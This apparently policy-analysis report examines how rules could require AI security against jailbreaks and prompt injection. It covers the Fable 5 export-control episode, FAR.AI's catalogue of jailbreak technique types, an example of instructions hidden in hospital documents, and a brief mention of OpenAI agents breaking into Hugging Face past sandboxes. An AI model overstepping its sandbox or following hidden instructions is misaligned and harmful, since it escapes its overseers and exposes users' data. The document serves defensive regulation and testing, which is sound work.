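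In August 2025 NIST set out plans for AI overlays covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. An overlay lists the controls for an agency to put in place, and an assessor can check them one by one. The controls are a mix of process rules and named tools, and a well-run agency can satisfy them without showing that its model resists every attack. Companies that sell AI to the government would probably feel the effects through their contracts.

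### A model withdrawn over a jailbreak

The order against Fable 5 followed none of these patterns. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

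Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply with the ban. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the ban the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

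Both sides have described a jailbreak as the reason, though the letter did not mention one. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the findings as minor and the vulnerabilities as simple and already known.

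Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but two of the eight models came from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result is right, attackers could already get the same help from other available models without the jailbreak.

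Accounts differ on what the government demanded. The letter did not require any level of security. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would have needed the same licence, and Anthropic could have met the terms only by checking every user's nationality or shutting the model down. According to Sacks, the government demanded that Anthropic fix one jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic largely met that demand within three weeks with the new classifier.

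No current general-purpose model could be expected to meet a general rule requiring its withdrawal from the market whenever somebody finds a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but independent evidence also supports it. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, whereas Anthropic described the Amazon technique as narrow.

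The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use. The order began as a total cut-off, but these terms are all process duties, much like those in an ordinary process rule.

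Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If the testers thought so of the old safeguards, it is unclear what measurable standard Fable 5 had failed in June.

The legal basis was uncertain too. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Export law also covers the "release" of technology, but a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The government might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through its answers, but existing rules do not usually treat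 the mere possibility of access as a release. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but called the order "standardless". S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress there had been no review by other agencies and none was required.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear to be the only clear case of a government restricting access to models because of a jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a government decision to restrict access to an OpenAI model soon afterwards, but there is no good evidence that a jailbreak was the reason.

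### The unpublished federal framework

An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave federal officials 60 days to create a framework for examining advanced models before release. Agencies will use a classified benchmarking process to assess a model's hacking abilities and decide whether the framework covers it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.

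Officials presented the AI model evaluation framework, which the public could not read, to AI companies at the White House on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the companies there agreed to it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary, that developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release, and that the executive order rules out treating the process as a licence.

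Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people who attended briefings, that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes models whose weights are public. The exclusion is strange on security grounds, because those are the models whose safeguards users can remove. It may make more sense as a way to avoid burdening open development.

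Nobody outside the process can tell what a model must do to pass, or whether there are any requirements. A developer that takes part may learn the government's concerns before release, which would be better than learning them three days afterward, as happened in June. But the framework gives no public assurance that the government would treat the next jailbreak differently, or that it would apply the same test to two competing companies.

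### The rules compared

For the two EU acts, the maximum fine is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

| Instrument | Main wording | Type of duty | Evidence accepted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | "Appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity | Outcome, at a level still to be set | Conformity assessment, with harmonised standards once they exist | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
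| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | "Adequate level" of cybersecurity, documented attacks on the model | Mostly process | Following the code, or other proof of compliance | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (main duties from December 2027) | No "known exploitable vulnerabilities" | Outcome, limited to known flaws | Risk assessment and technical documentation, with outside assessment for some products | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
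| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers "shall" assess threats and test before release | Process, with some named tools | The company's own records or an outside assessment | None |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | At least 90% acceptable answers, 95% of forbidden questions refused | Outcome on a fixed test | Test results submitted for registration | Refused registration, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
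| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Process, at a level the company chooses | Published framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Process | Published framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Process | Published framework, auditor's report | Civil penalties |
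| NIST control overlays | Selected security controls | Process and named tools | Control-by-control assessment | None for companies, except through contracts |
| US order on Fable 5 (June 12 to 30, 2026) | Licence for use by any foreign national | Restriction on access, with no security standard | None stated | Fines and prison under export law |
| US federal framework (August 2026) | Unpublished | Voluntary government testing before release | Unpublished | None known |

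## What should a rule demand when perfect security is out of reach?

In 2019 Marcus Comiter, in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, suggested that organisations test whether AI is suitable for a job before using it. The test would weigh how easily someone could attack the system, how much harm an attack would do, and whether a method without AI would work. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in *Hacking AI* (2020) that machine-learning flaws often cannot be patched the way flaws in ordinary software can. A 2023 report by CSET and Stanford, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, recommended extending existing security practice to AI and sharing information about incidents.

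These proposals accept that some attacks will succeed, but they leave open how secure a system has to be. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe four kinds of rule a legislator could use to settle that. A prescriptive rule names the behaviour or technology it requires. Licensing makes a company get permission before it sells anything. Performance-based regulation sets an outcome and leaves the method to the company. Management-based regulation sets a process in which the company assesses its own risks, writes a plan and follows it.

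### Controls an inspector can see

The simplest approach is to require specific controls on data, weights and infrastructure, such as signed files, a limit on copies of the weights and two people's approval for each copy. None of these controls depends on unsolved research, and an inspector can check them in an afternoon. They matter most for weights, because a developer can't undo a theft.

A company can have every control on the list and still be insecure. OpenAI had sandboxes and monitoring before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would have passed if inspectors had checked only whether those controls existed. Inspectors should instead run drills in which they try to copy the weights, set off an alarm at night, and time the response. These drills still wouldn't address jailbreaks, because a person can write one without access to the weights.

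Someone also has to inspect developers. RAND has outlined three arrangements in which the government enforces standards on high-risk developers, the government authorises developers for federal use, or an industry consortium certifies its members. A fourth keeps self-regulation but adds government intelligence and technical help. Authorisation for federal use is probably the easiest to start, because a government can set conditions on what it buys. However, it can't compel a developer that doesn't want government customers.

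### Reasonable care

A duty of reasonable care requires a developer to do what a careful developer in its position would do. A successful attack does not by itself prove that the developer broke this duty, which is fair when no known method stops every attack. The duty also becomes stricter as defences improve, without a new law.

But if courts judge care by what most companies do, a careless industry sets itself a low standard. In 1932 an American appeals court ruled on a case in which two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

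A court could reason the same way about jailbreaks, and it would have better evidence than the tugboat judges had, because outsiders have tested competing models under the same conditions. But a court decides how much care was required only after the harm, often years later, and an engineer needs to know before release, so a published minimum standard would help.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI tried to write such a minimum in July 2026, alongside its test of four leading models. Version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, set out in *AI Security Leaderboard*, has these parts:

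- **Harms covered:** help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks.
- **Attacks covered:** 67 jailbreak techniques and their combinations. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it (for example with a false claim of authority), 17 change its form, such as by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages.
- **Requirement:** the developer deploys reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably get practical help with the harms covered.
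- **Attacks left out:** any that search for a working prompt by adapting to the model's responses.

In FAR.AI's test, "reliably" meant that a jailbreak was universal in at least one domain.

The idea behind the standard is that a developer should withstand known attacks if its peers already deploy defences against them. FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, and filtering inputs and outputs separately, with filters that handle common encodings and take account of earlier messages. It also recommends training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

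This avoids the main defect of demanding perfect resistance. Two companies' models passed the test, so a company that fails can't claim that the task is impossible. Passing proves little, though, as FAR.AI makes clear. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the broader claim that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That seems right for the attacks in the standard but doubtful for adaptive attacks, which have beaten safeguards that their developers worked hard on.

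FAR.AI suggests that governments use the standard in procurement, in deciding which models and domains to test most, and as a reference point for international agreements. Its use in deciding what to test is the most convincing. A small government team could start by testing Grok 4.5 on hacking, where FAR.AI spent an average of $24 for each universal jailbreak it found, and test the domains that resisted attack later.

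Requiring the standard in government contracts would put useful pressure on developers, but it would not show that a product is safe for the office buying it. A tax office that buys a chatbot, for example, has little reason to fear that its clerks will ask how to make nerve agents. It should worry more about instructions hidden in taxpayers' documents. The test did not cover these, because FAR.AI sent its prompts directly to models that had no tools.

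A minimum standard can also discourage developers from exceeding it. Once a developer has passed, more filtering uses computing power and annoys customers, and a buyer who sees only "passed" has no reason to pay for it. FAR.AI partly avoids this by publishing the number of jailbreaks and their cost as well as the pass mark, but the two best models both had zero jailbreaks, so neither developer would gain from improving. A regulator could raise the standard on a fixed date each year to match what at least two developers already do. The leading developers would then control how fast the standard rises, and it would stop rising if they stopped improving.

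Growing model capabilities are another reason to keep raising it. A jailbreak that was a nuisance in a weak model may be dangerous in a strong one. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to decide how much stronger safeguards should get as models become more capable. The Minimal Standard doesn't provide one either.

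### A minimum price, and how long a jailbreak lasts

A rule could instead require that breaking a system cost at least a stated amount. Vassilev has a similar practical aim, which is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. A stated minimum explicitly allows for imperfect security, which the words "appropriate" and "adequate" allow only implicitly.

The measured cost of finding a jailbreak depends on who does the testing, and the first attacker may share the result. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $10 each. A rule can address the first problem by specifying the test method and date, so that the required cost is a pass mark for that test and not a claim about every possible attacker. Addressing the second requires fixing jailbreaks quickly, before they spread.

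Suppose a jailbreak costs c dollars to find, is worth v dollars a day to a criminal gang, and keeps working for T days until the developer blocks it. Searching for it pays only if

v × T > c.

If a jailbreak costs a gang $10,000 to find and earns $2,000 a day, one that lasts 30 days brings in $60,000, so the search is worth it. If the developer blocks it in three days, it brings in $6,000 and the gang loses money. Cutting the repair time by nine-tenths has the same effect on the gang's decision as making jailbreaks ten times as expensive to find, and it may be much easier. The calculation doesn't apply to someone who needs a single answer and isn't after money, such as a terrorist.

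Vassilev's proposal, as NIST presents it, has three parts. Red teams keep searching for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them. Developers keep updating the guardrails against what the red teams find. Organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proposal is hard to fault as a description of good practice, and it includes recovery, which gets little attention in most rules about AI.

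A rule that requires ongoing testing and updates is hard to enforce, because a company can test every day with weak attacks and nobody can say how much searching is enough. Updates can also block a larger number of harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. A workable rule would set requirements that can be checked by date and time, such as how often an outsider tests the system, how soon the developer must act on a finding, and how recently it must have practised a shutdown.

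Deadlines should depend on how serious a finding is. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

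The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in early December 2021 would have scored high, while one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. A regulator could set a deadline for each level, perhaps hours for CJS-4 and weeks for CJS-1. The Fable 5 order might have gone differently under such a scale, because the two sides would at least have had to argue about a score. But a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score them low.

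### Reports from outsiders

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, both companies required outsiders to join a programme and sign an agreement not to disclose anything without permission, even after a fix. Google pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, which makes Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

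Researchers also take a legal risk, because searching for harmful outputs breaks most developers' terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower secrecy agreements, published grading criteria and reporting channels that stay open all year. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and allow publication after a limited delay. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Gleave has an interest in wider access for outsiders because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but his account of the closed channels is easy to check.

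Delaying publication works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws. When the delay ends, a software company has usually fixed the flaw, so publication does little harm. But an AI developer may have blocked only one wording of a jailbreak, while the method still works on its own model and on three others. In that case, the clearinghouse could publish only that a serious jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to respond. Legal protection also needs conditions, or a criminal could claim after the fact to have been doing research. A sensible law would protect people who report promptly, collect no more harmful material than they need as evidence, and don't sell or use it.

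Protecting researchers works best when companies must also report incidents, because outsiders see jailbreaks while companies see break-ins. Both measures can fail if developers avoid recording risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may do this because the record could later help prove negligence.

### Liability for harm

Making companies pay for harm has one advantage over the other demands, since no official has to choose a number. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later wrote the test for negligence as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of the harm P times the size of the loss L. Suppose a check on outgoing data costs $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million leak from 3% to 1%. It prevents $100,000 in losses a year on average, so a company that omits it is negligent.

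Nobody knows P for attacks, because it depends on what attackers decide to do and can rise suddenly when someone publishes a method. The victim of a poisoning or a cyberattack may also be unable to show which model the attacker used, and the damage from a successful weapon could exceed the developer's total assets. Courts may also put most of the blame on the attacker.

Lawmakers can improve on this by requiring insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk asks about the safeguards. They can also reverse the incentive to keep no records by letting a court assume the worst about a company that ignored a report or kept no log. Developers disagree about how far liability should go. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, and Anthropic lobbied against it. OpenAI withdrew its support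 after public criticism.

### An argument that an outsider can attack

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is secure enough for a stated use. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a similar document, called a safety case. For an AI agent, the main claim might be that no email can make it send payroll data outside the company. The rest of the case would include reasons to believe that claim, such as that the software checks every recipient, along with test results for that check and the assumption that nobody has tampered with the check.

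Safety cases suit new technology because a regulator doesn't need to know the right controls in advance. The developer has to name its attackers and assumptions, and a reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument. FAR.AI regards full safety cases as necessary for strong security but difficult, since they need deep modelling of the risks. It chose a minimal standard partly because that is much simpler to define.

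A well-written argument that a system is safe can persuade people who want to be persuaded. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, the document arguing that it was safe, had missed the dangers that destroyed it, partly because those involved assumed that it was safe anyway. An outside reviewer helps only if they can run their own attacks and refuse approval, and if the developer can't replace them with someone more agreeable.

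### Private regulators

Governments may lack the staff to review such arguments. Clark and Hadfield propose regulatory markets, and their prototype was a problem in machine-learning security, the risk of adversarial attacks on models in commercial drones. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as the highest acceptable likelihood that malicious users can get at a drone's face-recognition software.
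2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences.
3. Every drone company must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one, and may switch.
4. The government tests the regulators, for instance by trying to break into drones they oversee, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

The regulators compete on cost and convenience, but the government requires the same outcome from all of them. They can pay engineers more than a ministry can. The government has to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

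Clark and Hadfield discuss the main worry, which is that a regulator paid by the companies it oversees may go easy on them, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. They answer that the government would check results and could put a lax regulator out of business. They also concede that the scheme needs enough customers. With only four or five developers of leading models, a regulator could lose a quarter of its income if one client left, so it would have a strong reason to keep that client happy. The scheme looks more practical for the thousands of companies that deploy AI than for the few that build the largest models.

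Regulatory markets could lower the cost of meeting a security target, but the government still has to set a measurable target and test systems against it as well as a real attacker would.

### When a breakable model should stay out

Where failure would be grave, some people would skip these refinements and ban any system that nobody can secure. Comiter's suitability test can lead to the same answer, which has a lot in its favor. A low failure rate is little comfort when one failure can kill someone, and a rule that keeps a model out of a dangerous job doesn't depend on any estimate of robustness.

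The usual argument against banning assistants that can't be fully secured is that people make mistakes too. Tired nurses misread charts, and clerks fall for fraudulent emails. If an assistant makes fewer mistakes in total than the staff it helps, banning it would lead to more deaths. This is a good argument about accidents but a weaker one about attacks, because a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, while hidden text that works on an assistant in one hospital will probably work the same day in 200 others that run the same version.

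Both sides can accept a limit, enforced by ordinary software, on what the model may do. A model that reads and drafts can be useful in a hospital even if it may never change a dose. This compromise fails when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon. In those cases, the only comparable limit is on who may use the model, as in Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5.

### Who bears the cost of strict rules

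Strict demands favour companies that can afford them. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic reports that it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before Fable 5's launch by moving staff from other teams, which a start-up can't do. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that their rivals would struggle to meet. This incentive is relevant when judging Anthropic's call for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

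Strict demands can also push people towards less secure models. A programmer whose harmless requests keep getting blocked may switch to a model that blocks less. Attackers switch too, and FAR.AI concludes that the security of the whole field depends heavily on the least secure of the capable models available. A strict rule that covered only two companies would mostly move the misuse to other models.

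FAR.AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact and argues that every leading developer should have to meet one minimum standard. On cost, it argues that newcomers can copy the defences the leaders had to invent, because those defences are public. It seems best to set the threshold by what a model can do, not by the size of the company. Most small firms build on somebody else's model, so they would either fall below the threshold or inherit that model's safeguards.

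Models with public weights don't fit this answer. Their users can switch off any filter, so a minimum standard that requires filters would amount to a ban on publishing capable models, while an exemption would give attackers a free alternative. FAR.AI tested only models that companies host themselves. Legislators have to decide whether the benefits of open publication justify an exemption, and they can't settle that with security tests.

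### Complying on paper

A company can satisfy any of these demands without becoming much more secure, so whoever drafts a rule should know the easiest way around it.

| Demand | What someone can check | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory controls | Whether each control exists and works in a drill | Install the alarm and ignore it |
| Reasonable care | What comparable developers do | Point to bad habits that the whole industry shares |
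| Floor of known attacks | Results on the listed techniques | Train filters on the list and nothing else |
| Minimum cost to break | What a tester spent before the first success | Hire a tester with an inefficient method |
| Testing, updating and recovery | Test dates, repair times, drills | Test often with weak attacks |
| Incident reporting and researcher protection | Whether reports got a timely answer | Grade every incident as minor |
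| Liability | Harm, its cause and neglected precautions | Keep few records |
| Assurance case | Whether the evidence supports each step | Leave out the awkward attacker |
| Limits on use | What the system can reach and do | Call a system that acts an "adviser" |

### One clause, drafted three times

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that can summarise outside documents for doctors, such as referral letters and patients' questionnaires, and look things up in patient records. A thief might hide instructions in a letter to get at other people's records. A patient who wants opioids might hide instructions in a questionnaire, telling the assistant to leave out another clinic's warning about past misuse.

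The hospital's first draft reads: *"The assistant shall resist all attacks."* A supplier could meet this only with an assistant that reads nothing from outside, which would be useless to the hospital. No test could show compliance either, because the next attack might work. Honest suppliers would refuse to sign, so the hospital would have to choose among less honest ones, who would sign, argue later that whatever happened was "misuse" and not an "attack", and include the expected lawsuits in the price.

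The second draft reads: *"The supplier shall take appropriate measures to protect the assistant against attack."* A supplier could meet this requirement with careful engineering, or with just a filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and a ten-page policy. The hospital would find it hard to prove a breach in either case. Developers' own promises are often just as vague. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic's standard for deploying its more dangerous models listed measures such as red-teaming and rapid repair without measurable protocols. A court or standards body could later define the vague terms, but that won't help the hospital this year.

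The third draft is longer:

1. **Attacker.** Anyone who can put text or images into a document that the assistant reads, and who knows how the assistant works, but who has no staff account and no help from staff.
2. **Budget.** Two experienced testers have 100 hours each and $10,000 for computing. They may revise their attacks after every attempt.
3. **Controls.** Software outside the model lets the assistant open only the record of a patient whom a member of staff has selected. The same software prevents it from sending messages, changing records or ordering treatment.
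4. **Test.** A tester chosen by the hospital finds no way past these controls within the budget. Of 300 varied attempts to use one document to change what the assistant reports from another, at most five succeed. The assistant also handles at least 970 of 1,000 ordinary documents without wrongly blocking them.
5. **Retest.** Every six months, and before any change to the model, its safeguards or its tools goes into use.
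6. **Response.** The supplier answers a report within one working day. If the tester confirms that an attack exposes records or alters medical information, the supplier switches off the affected function within four hours, and it stays off until a retest succeeds. The hospital practises working without the assistant once a year.

The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own according to the harm it fears. But they do separate good systems from bad ones: an assistant that fails on 1% of attempts like the tester's has about a 92% chance of passing the 300-attempt test, while one that fails on 5% has less than a 1% chance. The last part of the test stops a supplier from passing by blocking everything. If 2,000 outside documents arrive each week, staff would read about 60 themselves at the permitted 3%.

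A competent supplier could meet this clause with existing methods. The controls are ordinary permissions. To stop the questionnaire from hiding the other clinic's warning, the supplier could have the assistant summarise each document in a separate run and show the summaries side by side, so the model never processes one document's text while summarising another. A round of testing might cost $40,000 if testers charge $150 an hour. That is a lot for one small hospital, but 40 hospitals could share the main test for $1,000 each and check their own settings locally.

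A supplier could still try to evade the clause. The hospital can't see what runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier might secretly change the model. The contract should therefore fix the model version and require signed records of every change. A lenient tester might write 300 versions of one trick, so the attempts have to be varied and the tester should list the strategies behind them. The supplier might dispute every report, but the clause leaves the decision to the tester.

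The supplier breaches the contract if a control is missing, a test is overdue or it misses a deadline, and the hospital can prove each of these from records. A successful attack is not in itself a breach of contract. A gang that spends 2,000 hours on an attack may still get through, and so may a nurse with a staff account. The clause does not cover staff, so the hospital needs separate rules for them, as it did before it bought the assistant.
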